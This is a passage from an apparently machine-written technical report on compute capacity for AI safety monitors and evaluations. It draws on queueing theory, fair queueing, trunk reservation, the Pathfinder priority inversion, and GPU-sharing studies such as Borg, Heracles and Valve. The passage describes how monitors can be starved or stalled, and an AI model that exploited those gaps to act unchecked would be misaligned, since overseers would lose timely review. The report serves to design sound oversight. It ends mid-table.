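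A large pool has less need for preemption because its servers come free more often. But long jobs can still delay urgent work, even when it has priority. Suppose that in the earlier pool of 457 servers, three-second checks keep 16 servers busy on average. If the checks pause briefly, hour-long jobs could fill every server. When the checks resume, a server comes free only about every eight seconds, and some 40 checks arrive in that time. Monitoring needs about two minutes to get 16 servers back, and by then more than 300 checks are waiting.

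Top priority helps monitors most when the system is overloaded. If total demand rises to 120 per cent of capacity, with monitors still accounting for 15 points of that, a check waits about 1.2 job lengths while the queue of other work grows without limit. Cobham's original formula overstates this wait, and Cobham (1955), in *Letter to the Editor*, withdrew the claim that it applied to a permanently saturated system. If customers rank first instead, monitors get only the capacity customers leave unused. When customers need 90 per cent of the accelerator and monitors need 15, a third of the checks never run. Peter Dordal's *Queuing and Scheduling*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives the condition for complete starvation, which is that higher-ranking work takes 100 per cent of capacity. Dordal's remedy is to cap high-priority traffic at a fixed fraction of capacity.

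Monitors need that cap even when they have top priority, because other teams will want the same priority. At 95 per cent utilisation, urgent jobs wait 1.1 job lengths if they account for 15 of those 95 percentage points, 1.9 if they account for 50, 4.8 for 80 and 9.5 for 90. If all the work is urgent, every job waits 19 job lengths, the same as with no priority system. When urgent work accounts for 90 points, the remaining ordinary jobs wait 190 job lengths, which gives their owners a strong reason to relabel them as urgent. A developer who at first gives top priority only to monitors, and later extends it to paying customers with strict deadlines, could remove most of the protection even if the monitors stay the same.

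### A share that others may borrow

Fair queueing guarantees everyone a minimum share, which priority does not do for the lower ranks. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, developed it for network gateways, the machines that pass packets from one network to another. With a first-come, first-served queue, one computer that sends fast enough can take almost the whole outgoing line. The engineer John Nagle had proposed giving each sender its own queue and taking one packet from each in turn, so that a flood of packets would lengthen only the sender's own queue. However, a sender with long packets still got more of the line than one with short packets.

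Demers and colleagues corrected this with an imaginary line that takes one bit from each waiting queue per round. The gateway calculates the round in which each packet would finish on that line and sends the packets in that order:

finish number = packet length + the larger of (finish number of the sender's previous packet, current round)

The same method works for an accelerator if each round gives every waiting queue one second of work. Suppose only customers' ten-second requests have been waiting, so their finish numbers are 10, 20, 30 and so on. A three-second check that arrives in round 12 gets the number 15. It waits eight seconds for request 20, which is already running, and then runs before all the queued requests. If ten checks arrive together, they get the numbers 15, 18, 21 and so on up to 42, so five of them run before request 30. A few checks are therefore handled almost as if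 they had priority, but a large number must alternate with customers' requests.

Demers and colleagues also included an optional head start for senders that have recently been idle, which shortens their delay without increasing their long-run share. That would suit monitors whose checks arrive in occasional bursts.

The rule divides capacity by max-min fairness, which gives nobody more than they ask for and makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If three users sharing ten accelerators ask for 2, 5 and 7, they get 2, 4 and 4. A user that asks for little gets all of it, which would suit monitors, but the result depends on who counts as a user. Demers and colleagues note that a share for each process encourages people to start more processes, and a share for each sender is unfair to a file server that legitimately sends a lot. If a developer counts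 every customer session as a user and the whole monitoring system as one user, then with a thousand active sessions the monitors are entitled to about a thousandth of the capacity.

Weighted shares let others use guaranteed capacity while its holder is idle. In Dordal's example, three departments have shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. When the third is idle, the other two divide its capacity in proportion to their own shares, which gives them 25 and 75 per cent of the total. A developer can set the monitors' guaranteed share in the same way.

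### How firm the guarantee is

Parekh and Gallager (1993), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, showed that weighted fair queueing can guarantee a maximum delay as well as an average rate. The protected user has to declare a burst size σ and a long-run rate r. In any period of t seconds it may then send at most σ + rt of work. A device called a leaky bucket can enforce this: permits drip into a bucket at rate r, the bucket holds at most σ of them, and work can enter only with a permit. If the guaranteed rate g is at least r, then:

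longest delay = σ / g

Real packets are sent whole, which adds a delay of at most the time the line takes to send one maximum-size packet. Parekh and Gallager (1991) proved the bound for whole networks in an earlier report. The bound holds whatever the other users send, even if they overload the system so badly that their own queues never clear.

For example, suppose monitors need 15 per cent of an accelerator on average, have a guaranteed share of 20 per cent, and may send up to four three-second checks at once. Those twelve seconds of work take at most 12 / 0.2 = 60 seconds, plus ten for a customer request that has already started, so every verdict arrives within 70 seconds, however many customers are waiting. With top priority, the same burst would take at most 22 seconds. The guaranteed share protects the monitors less, but it leaves customers a guarantee of 80 per cent. To cut the monitors'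 limit to 30 seconds, the developer would have to guarantee them 60 per cent of the accelerator, four times their average need. Customers could borrow most of that share, so little would stand idle, but it could not be guaranteed to anyone else.

The bound holds only if the guaranteed share g is at least the monitoring load r. If the load doubles from 15 to 30 per cent while the share stays at 20 per cent, monitoring falls behind by six seconds of work, or two checks, for every minute that customer work fills the rest of the accelerator. After an hour of this, 120 checks are in the queue and a new one waits half an hour.

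This failure is hard to detect in advance because monitors borrow capacity that customers leave idle. While they can borrow enough, all checks run on time, even at twice the declared rate, so a test during a quiet period would not find the problem. The shortage appears only when customers reclaim their share, which is also when there is most to check.

The leaky bucket can also hide delay. Parekh and Gallager's bound covers delay only after work enters the system, so it excludes time spent waiting for a permit. If monitors exceed their declared rate, the excess checks wait for permits while the measured delay inside the system stays within the bound. A developer therefore needs to measure delay from the moment an agent proposes an action.

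Guarantees can also add up to more than the available capacity. Dordal describes a line that carries four packets per millisecond, with two guaranteed to one sender and three to another. When both are busy, each gets four fifths of its guarantee. Suppose a developer with ten accelerators has promised three to monitors, seven to customers and five to researchers. In a busy hour, each group gets two thirds of its promised share, so the monitors get two accelerators. In the earlier example, two accelerators exactly matched the monitors' average load, with no margin, so their queue grows without limit.

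Some schemes penalize users for having used idle capacity. Parekh and Gallager compare fair queueing with virtual clock, a scheme in which each packet moves its sender's clock forward by the time the packet would have taken at the guaranteed rate. In their example, two users have equal shares. The first has the line to itself for 900 seconds and sends a packet every second, then the second starts to send 450 packets at the same pace. Under virtual clock, the first user's clock has run ahead, so all 450 of the second user's packets go first, even though the first user had used only capacity that the second left idle. Under fair queueing, the two alternate from the moment the second starts. If a monitor used idle accelerators overnight to clear a backlog, virtual clock could block it the next morning.

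### A few free circuits

Telephone exchanges refuse calls instead of queueing them, so they protect important ones by another method, trunk reservation. *Blocking Probabilities for an Underloaded or Overloaded Link with Trunk Reservation* (2005) describes it for a single link. The link accepts an ordinary call only if more than R circuits are free, but it accepts a protected call if any circuit is free. No particular circuit is set aside for protected calls.

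Holding back even a very small amount of capacity, R, strongly protects priority calls. *Optimal Trunk Reservation for an Overloaded Link* (2010) deals with a link that could carry all its protected calls, but not the protected and ordinary calls together. An example is a link with 100 circuits, a protected load of 20 and an ordinary load of 100, where both kinds of call have the same average length.

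| Arrangement | Protected calls refused | Ordinary calls refused | Circuits idle on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 19.6% | 19.6% | 3.6 |
| 1 circuit held back | 3.9% | 23.5% | 4.2 |
| 3 circuits held back | 0.17% | 25.9% | 5.9 |
| 5 circuits held back | 0.008% | 27.7% | 7.7 |
| Separate groups of 34 and 66 | 0.12% | 35.7% | 15.7 |

*Calculated for random arrivals and exponential call lengths.*

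Holding back three circuits protects urgent calls almost as well as a separate group of 34 and leaves ten fewer circuits idle. When only protected calls can enter, circuits come free about five times as fast as new protected calls arrive, so each further circuit held back makes it roughly five times less likely that a protected call finds every circuit busy. Holding back circuits also still works well if the developer has misjudged the protected load. If that load doubles to 40, the link with three circuits held back refuses 1.8 per cent of protected calls, while the separate group of 34 refuses 22 per cent.

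Hunt and Laws call trunk reservation "simple, robust and extremely effective" in *Optimization via trunk reservation in single resource loss systems under heavy traffic* (1997). Kelly, who studied telephone routing, agrees that it can be extremely efficient but warns that using it on one link can have effects throughout the network. Calls that one link refuses may go to other links, and the same would be true of customer requests that one data centre passes to another.

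A developer could copy the rule by starting a customer request only if at least a few slots, say three, would remain free afterwards. The rule works because ordinary calls end soon. If ordinary jobs last an hour and checks last three seconds, long jobs take the other slots whenever few checks are running and still hold them when more checks arrive. The checks can then count on only the three reserved slots. To protect a load of 16 against such jobs, the developer would have to hold back roughly the 24 servers of a dedicated pool, or limit how many servers long jobs may occupy.

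### The Mars Pathfinder resets

Urgent work can also stall while it waits for something other than a processor. A few days after the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997, its computer began to reset itself. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) describes the problem, based on a conference talk. *What really happened on Mars* (Reeves, 1998), a first-hand account by Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, corrects that version.

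One processor ran everything, and urgent tasks could interrupt less urgent ones. A top-ranking task set up the traffic on the data line to the instruments eight times a second, and the third-ranking task distributed the results. A weather instrument had its own low-ranking task. The distribution and weather tasks sometimes needed the same list in memory, and a lock allowed only one of them to use it at a time.

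While the weather task held the lock, several medium-priority tasks interrupted it. The distribution task then needed the lock and had to wait for the weather task, which couldn't run because the medium-priority tasks ranked above it and had plenty to do. The medium-priority tasks were therefore delaying the distribution task, even though it ranked above them. When the highest-priority task next ran, it detected that the distribution task had not finished, treated this as a serious fault and reset the computer. Each reset prevented the rest of that day's planned activities, but no data already collected was lost, contrary to what Jones had heard.

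Engineers call this priority inversion. Priority inheritance fixes it by temporarily giving a task that holds a lock the rank of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task would then have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks just long enough to release the lock. Pathfinder's operating system offered priority inheritance, but its maker had left it off by default in that function because the function ran faster without it. According to *Priority Inversion*, a later magazine version of Reeves's account, the team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours, using tracing tools it had deliberately left in the flight software, and then changed the setting on the spacecraft.

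The fault had also occurred before the landing, but the team could not reproduce it. They had tested up to the highest data rates they expected, and the actual rates on Mars were higher. The fault occurred only when weather data coincided with heavy medium-priority traffic.

A monitor with top priority, or even its own accelerators, could stall in the same way. Suppose it reads each agent's history from a database, and a low-priority clean-up job has locked the records. If customer traffic keeps that job from running, the monitor's checks stop and its accelerators sit idle. More accelerators would not help, and the formulas above would not predict the stall because they count only one kind of resource. Pathfinder's software at least detected its stall at once, because one task checked eight times a second that another had finished.

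### Reserving capacity or buying more

In the 1990s, network engineers disagreed about whether the internet should let users reserve capacity. Opponents argued that people would accept reservations only if the network had enough capacity that it rarely refused one. They said a network with that much capacity would serve everyone well without reservations, and a little more would make up for any remaining difference. Breslau and Shenker tested this argument with a mathematical model in *Best-Effort versus Reservations* (1998), and admitted a bias in favour of reservations.

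In the model, identical users share a line. The network either admits everyone and divides the capacity equally or, if it uses reservations, turns users away once the line is full. "Rigid" uses, such as a traditional telephone call, are worthless with less than their required capacity. If the line fits 100 such calls and a 101st joins, all 101 fail, so refusing one call saves the other 100. "Adaptive" uses, such as a video that can drop to a lower picture quality, lose value gradually as their capacity shrinks.

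The opponents were right when demand stays close to its average, as it does with random, independent arrivals. The two networks then perform almost identically once capacity is slightly above average demand. Reservations can matter much more when demand varies widely. If demand follows an exponential distribution and capacity is twice the average demand, rigid users get 86 per cent of the possible value with reservations and 59 per cent in the open network. The open network would need capacity of 3.5 times the average demand to match that. The extra capacity it needs grows as both networks get larger, because each added unit improves the open network less and less. For adaptive users, the two networks differ by less than one percentage point when capacity is twice the average demand.

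If demand varies even more widely, so that very high demand is rare but not negligible, reservations keep an advantage for rigid uses however cheap capacity becomes. Breslau and Shenker call their results "frustratingly ambiguous" and conclude that someone has to find out how real demand varies. Seven years later, Heckmann and Schmitt extended the models in *Best-Effort Versus Reservations Revisited* (2005) and still described the question as much debated.

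The network model doesn't address which users to refuse, because it treats them all alike. That choice matters in monitoring, where a developer would do better to refuse new agent sessions than checks. But the distinction between rigid and adaptive uses still applies. A synchronous check with a strict time limit is rigid, because a verdict after the limit is worthless. A monitor that can switch to a smaller model for a few minutes is adaptive, and it has less need for reserved capacity if the developer accepts the poorer verdicts.

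Breslau and Shenker's extended model is closer to a long agent session. It assumes that a user's experience is only as good as its worst moment, as when one bad minute ruins a video call. For adaptive uses and exponential demand, this assumption raises the advantage of reservations from less than 0.01 to 0.21 at the same capacity, on a scale where 1 is perfect service. An agent that works for hours will probably pass through several busy periods, and a harmful action in any of them can cause damage, so the monitor's average performance is a poor measure of how well it protects against such actions.

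## Experiments with urgent and background work on the same machines

The formulas for priority and guaranteed shares assume that a job entitled to a server gets all of it, at full speed. On real machines, jobs that run side by side share caches, memory, power and data links, so researchers have to measure how well these methods protect urgent work. Google published two influential studies of this on ordinary processors in 2015. The most useful tests on accelerators are from 2025 and 2026.

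### Twenty to thirty per cent more machines

Borg is the software that assigns Google's jobs to machines, which it manages in groups called cells. In 2015 a typical cell had about 10,000 machines, and most machines ran urgent and background work side by side. Many other organisations kept separate clusters for the two. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues calculated how many more machines Google would have needed if it had done the same, in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015).

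The researchers could not experiment on live cells, so they used a simulator that contained Borg's own scheduling code. They loaded it with a snapshot of the jobs in 15 large cells from one afternoon in October 2014. The simulator removed machines at random, repacking the whole workload from scratch each time, until it no longer fitted. The researchers repeated this process, which the paper calls compaction, eleven times for each cell. They took a figure near the upper end of the results because an administrator would want to be fairly sure that the work fits. They then did the same with production jobs (mostly long-running services) in one cell and all other jobs (mostly batch work) in another. In the median cell, the separated workloads needed 20 to 30 per cent more machines than the combined workload.

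In the earlier example with loads of 16 and 400, a separate pool for monitors took only 1.6 per cent more servers. Borg's figure is much higher mainly because Google's teams reserved enough for rare surges, such as a denial-of-service attack, and used far less most of the time. The square-root rule covers only random fluctuations. Suppose production jobs normally keep 60 machines busy. They would need 76 under the square-root rule with b = 2, but their owners reserve 100 to cover surges. If batch jobs need 25 machines, two separate cells need 125 in total. In a shared cell, the batch jobs fit into the 40 machines that production has reserved but isn't using, so 100 are enough.

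Borg does this lending automatically. Each job has a limit, the most it may use, and Borg reserves the whole limit for the first five minutes. It then slowly lowers the reservation to what the job actually uses plus a safety margin, and raises it quickly if use goes up. Batch jobs can borrow the difference between the limit and the reservation, but production jobs never rely on borrowed capacity. If a machine runs short because an estimate was wrong, Borg kills or slows batch jobs, not production jobs. In the median cell, about 20 per cent of the workload ran on borrowed capacity. Google also tried a smaller safety margin in one live cell for a week, and slightly more jobs ran out of memory. It then chose a margin between the old and new ones for its other cells.

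The 20 to 30 per cent figure does not apply directly to monitors, because production jobs held about 70 per cent of the allocated processor capacity in a typical cell, while monitors hold a small reserve that can't waste much. In the earlier example, the monitors have 24 of the 464 servers, and 8 of those 24 are idle on average. If the developer doubled the pool to 48 to cover rare surges, 32 would be idle on average, or 7 per cent of the larger fleet, and batch evaluations could use most of them.

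Sharing also slowed Google's programs, but only by about 3 per cent on average. Verma and colleagues sampled about 12,000 production tasks over a week and found that each instruction took an average of 1.58 processor cycles in shared cells and 1.53 in dedicated ones. The two kinds of cell may have run different programs, so the researchers also measured Borg's local agent, which runs on every machine. It ran 1.19 times as fast in dedicated cells, although this comparison gives too much weight to lightly loaded machines. Even with this larger slowdown, they judged sharing cheaper than buying the extra machines.

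### Low priority was not enough

An average slowdown of 3 per cent is a poor guide to the slowest requests, which are the ones that miss a time limit. *Heracles* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) measured the slowest requests in three Google services with strict targets: web search, a service that sorts snippets of text into clusters, and a store that looks up values in memory. Each shared a server with a background job that labelled images. The operating system gave the background job low priority and a very small share of processor time, but did nothing else to limit it.

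Web search missed its response-time target even at 5 per cent of peak traffic, when the slowest 1 per cent of searches took at least 1.58 times as long as allowed. From 45 per cent of peak traffic upwards, they took more than three times as long as allowed. The in-memory store was already that slow at 15 per cent. One cause was that the operating system let the urgent and background jobs use the same processor core. To find other causes, the researchers ran test programs that each strained a single resource. A program that saturated the memory bandwidth made the in-memory store take more than three times as long as allowed at most traffic levels, although the store never needs more than about 20 per cent of that bandwidth.

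Heracles is a control program that protects the urgent service from background work. It keeps the two on separate cores, gives each its own part of the cache, slows the background cores when the urgent ones lack power, and caps the background job's outgoing network traffic. The processors could not divide memory bandwidth, so Heracles measures it and takes cores away from the background job before the bandwidth runs out. Every 15 seconds it also compares the urgent service's response time with the target. If the margin falls below 10 per cent, Heracles prevents the background job from growing. Below 5 per cent, it takes cores away from the job, and if the service misses its target, it stops the job for several minutes.

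With Heracles, none of the three services missed its target in any test. On a cluster of tens of servers replaying 12 hours of search traffic, effective utilisation averaged 90 per cent and never fell below 80 per cent. Effective utilisation is the sum of both jobs' output, each measured as a share of what that job could achieve with the machine to itself.

Heracles solved an easier problem than a monitor would pose. It protects only one urgent service per server, and stops all background work when that service's traffic exceeds 85 per cent of the server's capacity.

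### Three ways to share a GPU

GPUs offer fewer controls for sharing than ordinary processors do. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three ways programs can share an Nvidia chip. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip, which computes nothing while switching between them. Multi-Process Service (MPS) is software that runs several programs at once, each on a set percentage of the chip's compute units. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself into up to seven slices.

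| Method | What a program has to itself | What it shares with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The compute units, for a short turn | Everything else |
| MPS | A percentage of the compute units | Memory capacity and bandwidth, cache, data links, power |
| MIG | Compute units, memory and most of the cache system | Data links, power, one table of memory addresses |

*How programs share an Nvidia GPU.*

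Another weakness of MPS for safety work is that a fatal fault in one program makes every other program running on the chip at that moment fail too. MIG prevents this but is rigid. Cutting an H100 into seven slices leaves 20 of its 132 compute units (15 per cent) unusable, and an operator can't resize slices while programs are running on them. Systems that serve several language models from one GPU therefore tend to use MPS, according to *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026).

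Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared the methods for safety-critical uses such as cars. They ran two copies of an image-recognition network on one A100. The protected copy ran at the highest speed it could reliably sustain alone, with a fixed time limit for each image, while the other copy gradually sped up. With a medium-sized network, the protected copy missed its time limit most often under plain sharing, less often under MPS and almost never under MIG. With the largest network, it sometimes missed the limit even under MIG once the other copy was running fast. Some networks were also slower in a MIG slice from the start. One medium-sized network could reliably process 95 images a second on the whole chip but only 76 in a slice with three of the chip's seven parts.

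### How neighbours slow a reserved slice

Background work can slow urgent work by competing for the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. In *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters*, Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija (2025) gave a protected job its own MIG slice on an A100 and a target of 15 milliseconds per request. During the test they switched two neighbouring jobs on and off, one that moved large files through the link and one that trained a model. The protected job missed its target for 16.4 per cent of requests. They then added a controller that responds to slow requests by enlarging the slice, moving the job away from a busy link or throttling a neighbour. Misses fell to 11.1 per cent, and throughput fell by 3 per cent. The paper compares the controller with a fixed slice, not with an empty machine, so some of the misses may have had causes other than the neighbouring jobs.

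A language model with 7 billion parameters also missed its target in a fixed slice. The slowest 1 per cent of its requests waited at least 232 milliseconds for the first token, against a target of 200. The controller reduced this to 199 milliseconds, but resizing a slice took about 18 seconds. In the earlier example, where three-second checks keep 16 servers busy, 96 more checks would arrive in those 18 seconds, so resizing suits slow changes in demand better than sudden bursts.

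Schieffer and colleagues found that a program in the smallest slice of an H100 could use all the bandwidth in one direction of the link to the main processor, so limiting a program to a small slice does not protect the link.

Slices also share one power supply. In the same paper, training a small language model alone on an H100 took 500 to 650 watts. Seven copies in separate slices exceeded the chip's 700-watt limit, and the chip repeatedly lowered its clock speed. A monitor in one of those slices would have slowed down because of the power the other slices used. A quantum simulation, by contrast, hit the power limit when it had the whole chip, but seven copies in slices stayed below it. *Mosaic* (2026), which describes a system that predicts interference between programs on a GPU, reports that throttling was relatively infrequent and varied between chips and installations.

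Power limits matter more on small devices. When Martín and colleagues ran two networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a board for robots and similar machines, the board approached its 20-watt limit and its clock fell to about half speed. Giving each network its own compute units protected neither from the slowdown. On a larger board with more power, the same division worked almost perfectly.

A less obvious problem with MIG is that its slices share the table of addresses the chip uses to find data in memory. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that programs in different slices slow each other down when they compete for this table.

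Extreme delays are rare. In an older test on an embedded GPU, *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) found single operations that took 1,200 times as long as normal when two programs shared the chip, but fewer than 0.5 per cent of operations were slowed more than tenfold. Even a 1,200-fold delay may not matter to a monitor, because an operation that normally takes ten microseconds would then take 12 milliseconds, which is negligible in a three-second check. The delays in Darzi's test were also a matter of milliseconds. Such interference could hurt a classifier that has to answer within a tenth of a second, but for a monitor that reasons at length, a queue for too few accelerators is a far bigger danger.

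### Language-model requests in one pool

*Niyama* (2025), a paper on serving language models, reports that most companies kept one GPU fleet for interactive requests and another for batch work. Several groups have since tried to serve both from one pool. This is difficult because a language-model server first processes a request's whole prompt (a stage called prefill), then generates one token at a time for every request in its current batch. A short urgent request may therefore have to wait while the server processes another request's very long prompt.

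Reordering requests helps to some extent. All requests in a batch advance at the same pace, so the one with the strictest time limit determines the maximum batch size. *AccelGen* (2025) grouped requests with similar limits instead of taking them in order of arrival. The server met its limits 16 per cent more often and used 37 per cent more of the GPU's computing power. This gives a developer whose checks have strict limits a reason to batch those checks together rather than scatter them among background jobs.

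A server can also pause requests that are ahead of schedule. In *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), the server pauses a request for a few steps if the request has produced tokens faster than its target requires, which lets the server process a new prompt sooner. It handles the rest of the queue in order of deadline. Pausing only helps while some requests have time to spare, so *Serving Hybrid LLM Loads with SLO Guarantees Using CPU-GPU Attention Piggybacking* (2026) restricts even urgent work, admitting new urgent prompts only if those already in progress can still meet their limits. If the urgent work were safety checks, some of them would have to wait to be admitted, and the developer would again need to decide whether to fail open or closed.

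### Background work that stops within a millisecond

The largest test so far is from Tencent, the Chinese internet company. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on about 8,050 of Tencent's GPUs. Each GPU serves an urgent workload, such as a chat assistant, and does offline work, such as document processing, whenever the urgent workload is idle. Before this, much of the capacity sat idle because Tencent had to keep enough for bursts of demand.

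Earlier systems were either slow to stop offline work or stopped it too often. One could interrupt only between operations, but language-model servers usually bundle all the operations for one step, so an urgent request had to wait for the whole step. ConServe could stop between a model's layers, which still took up to hundreds of milliseconds when an offline job was processing a 32,000-token prompt. GPreempt switched quickly but resumed offline work in the brief gaps between tokens, so it had to interrupt that work again at every token.

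Valve works at a lower level, on the channels through which programs submit work to a GPU. When an urgent request arrives, Valve disables the offline program's channels, and the GPU saves the state of the interrupted computation on the chip so that the computation can continue later from the same point. This takes less than a millisecond, even on a machine with eight GPUs. Valve lets offline work resume only after the urgent workload has been idle for twice the longest gap between tokens, so each urgent request interrupts offline work at most once.

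Memory is harder to reassign than computing time because it holds both workloads' working data. When the urgent workload needs more, Valve stops the offline program before transferring some of its memory, so that nothing can read or write that memory during the transfer. The offline program later recomputes what it lost. To make such transfers rare, Valve keeps spare memory for urgent requests. It enlarges this reserve sharply when 90 per cent of it is in use and shrinks it in small steps.

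Over one week, offline work ran for an average of 34.6 per cent of GPU time. It did as much as 2,170 GPUs running only offline work would have done, or 27 per cent of the fleet. Liu and colleagues replayed ten pairs of real workloads on a test cluster to measure the harm to urgent requests. The wait for the first token rose by less than 5 per cent in every pair, and the time for each later token by less than 2 per cent. These increases in delay don't measure how many requests missed a deadline.

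The same replays show why memory lending has to be flexible. Limiting offline work to memory that had been free throughout the past hour kept urgent requests safe, but it cut offline throughput by 9 to 100 per cent in four of the ten pairs. Letting offline work keep whatever memory it had taken made urgent requests in four pairs wait significantly longer for their first token.

A developer could use this method to make a monitors' reserve much cheaper, by giving the monitors their own accelerators and running evaluations there whenever the monitors leave them idle. If a check normally takes 200 milliseconds to produce its first token, a 5 per cent increase adds 10 milliseconds, which most synchronous monitors could tolerate. Many evaluations could also tolerate the interruptions, since they resume where they stopped. However, an evaluation that measures how much a model achieves in a fixed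 time would need a clock that stops during the pauses.

Returning an accelerator takes much longer if the server has to rearrange a model first. *Nitsum* (2026) examines servers that change the number of GPUs each model is spread over as demand shifts. With simple methods, each change took seconds to tens of seconds because the server had to reload the model and move its working records. A server that changed often spent most of its time on this work and completed almost no requests on time. A promise to return capacity on demand is therefore much more useful if the monitor's model stays in memory while others use the accelerator.

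### Guard models without competitors

No one appears to have published a test in which the protected job is a safety classifier or guard model and other work competes with it for the same accelerators. Two recent papers come fairly close.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on one H200 GPU while a second model answered the user on another. The classifier added no delay because its verdict was always ready before the other model finished its 200-token answer. It occupied about 140 gigabytes of memory, a whole GPU's worth. This shows that a synchronous monitor with its own accelerator can run without adding delay, but no other work shared the classifier's GPU during the test.

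*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model in commercial use that checks every request and response. The target is to answer 90 per cent of calls within 100 milliseconds. At loads of 5 to 50 calls a second, the model answered 90 per cent within 57 to 61 milliseconds, about 30 per cent faster than on the general-purpose serving system it had used before. It produces only one token per check, and the system rejects overlong prompts, 2.1 per cent of the total, before they reach a GPU. The measurements show how the guard model performs as its own traffic grows, but not how it performs when other work shares its machines.

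Monitors would also differ from the urgent work in the larger tests. Heracles and Valve protect a service for users from background jobs that can always stop. Monitors would compete with that service as well as with background jobs, and customers will not accept a five-minute pause. Evaluations could take the place of Valve's offline work, but Valve's results don't cover a pool in which monitors and customers both need more capacity at the same moment, as they often will.

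### Rare overloads and human decisions

Most of these tests are too short to include a serious shortage. If one happens every three months on average, a 12-hour recording has about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing one, and a week-long recording about 8 per cent. Borg's simulations used a snapshot of a single moment, so they measured whether the jobs fitted, not how long they waited. The 20 to 30 per cent figure is relative to compacted cells, without the large amount of spare capacity that Google deliberately kept in its real cells for surges and large failures.

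The tests also depend on having background work to remove. If demand still exceeds capacity after a developer has stopped every evaluation and training job, better preemption can't help. *Niyama* reports that language-model servers in 2025 handled such overload by rejecting excess requests regardless of importance, or by favouring short ones. Favouring short requests might suit a monitor that checks single commands but would disadvantage one that reads whole sessions.

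Researchers also decide in advance which job is urgent, and no users contest that decision during the test. The Borg paper gives some idea of how people behave when their own work is at stake. Users bought quota, which gave them the right to run jobs at a given priority, and many bought extra in case of future shortages. When early versions of Borg failed to stop jobs on the same machine from interfering with each other, some users inflated their requests so that fewer jobs would fit beside theirs, and others asked for dedicated machines. Google charged more for higher priority and did not let production jobs evict one another.

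Borg's highest priority band, above production, was for monitoring, presumably of the health of machines and services. A developer could put safety monitors in a similar band, but managers could lower their priority in a week when paying customers are waiting.

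## How long evaluations wait and how much capacity idles in AI clusters

Records from working AI clusters show how companies and universities rank their jobs and how long the lowest-ranked jobs wait. Few of these records identify which jobs are evaluations, and no published set appears to separate safety monitors from other work. The best evidence on evaluations comes from one Chinese laboratory in 2023, so it describes an earlier generation of models.

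### Last in the queue in Shanghai

In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied records from March to August 2023 at Acme, a datacentre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The records cover two clusters used only to develop language models: Seren, with 2,288 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and Kalos, with 2,416. The laboratory served its finished models from a separate cluster, so the records include no customer traffic and no monitors checking it.

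Most of the capacity went to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Other jobs fine-tuned models, debugged code or ran evaluations. The laboratory evaluated each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining) so that developers could adjust the training if something went wrong. These evaluations mostly measured the model's quality, such as whether it could write correct programs, rather than its safety.

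| Jobs on Kalos | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time | Usual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% | under 4 GPUs |
| Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% | often over 100 GPUs |

At Acme, evaluations were the smallest and shortest jobs, yet they waited longest. Earlier studies of other companies' clusters had found that large jobs wait longer than small ones. Acme differed because it had reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining. Evaluations ran at low priority on the remaining GPUs, and developers submitted them in large batches, so they also queued behind one another. Hu and colleagues show clearly which jobs waited longest, but they plot the waits as curves and do not state a typical wait in minutes.

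Ranking such small jobs last gains very little. By Kleinrock's conservation law, making every evaluation on Kalos wait an extra hour would save each pretraining job about half a minute, although the law assumes that each job needs only one server. The laboratory's real concern was that a pretraining run needs hundreds of GPUs at once. Hu and colleagues also considered the overhead of restarting such a run too high to justify interrupting it for evaluations.

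### GPUs that wait while tests are marked

Evaluations also wasted GPU time once they started. Hu and colleagues followed one job that tested a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The job took a little under four minutes. It spent the first 65 seconds loading the model and preparing the questions, and the last 42 seconds running the model's programs to check whether they worked, which doesn't need a GPU. The GPU was therefore generating answers for only about half the time. For some other tests, scoring the answers left the GPU idle for up to 30 minutes.

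The laboratory wrote a program called the trial coordinator to remove this waste. It loads the model into each machine's main memory once, because evaluations slowed each other down when each fetched its own copy over the link to storage. It ends the GPU job as soon as the model's answers are saved, and scores them on CPUs. Since developers know roughly how long each test takes, the coordinator can also split long tests and group short ones to keep all the GPUs busy.

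In a trial with 63 sets of test questions, the whole batch finished 1.3 times as fast on one eight-GPU machine and 1.8 times as fast on four such machines. The trial timed a batch that already had its machines, so it doesn't show how much the queue would shrink, but shorter jobs free their GPUs sooner for waiting jobs.

### What a reserve would have cost

Evaluations used 0.8 per cent of GPU time on Kalos, an average of at most 19 GPUs, since part of the cluster may have had no jobs. A reserve of twice that load would need 39 GPUs, which requires five machines with eight GPUs each. If 19 of those 40 GPUs were busy on average, the other 21, or 0.9 per cent of the cluster, would be idle.

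The figure is low because the load was low. A reserve of twice the average load always leaves as much capacity idle as the work uses, so if evaluations took 5 per cent of a cluster, another 5 per cent would sit idle. Safety evaluations of agents that work for hours or days could well need a larger share of a cluster than quick quality tests did in 2023.

The average also doesn't show that evaluations arrive in batches. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in the six months, so roughly 100 evaluations a day. Each checkpoint was tested on about 60 sets of questions. If each set was a separate job, fewer than two batches arrived per day, about 14 hours apart. A reserve with twice the capacity needed for the average load would clear a batch in half the time between batches, or about seven hours on Kalos, whatever the size of the jobs.

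| Reserve | Idle share of the cluster | Time to clear a batch |
|---|---|---|
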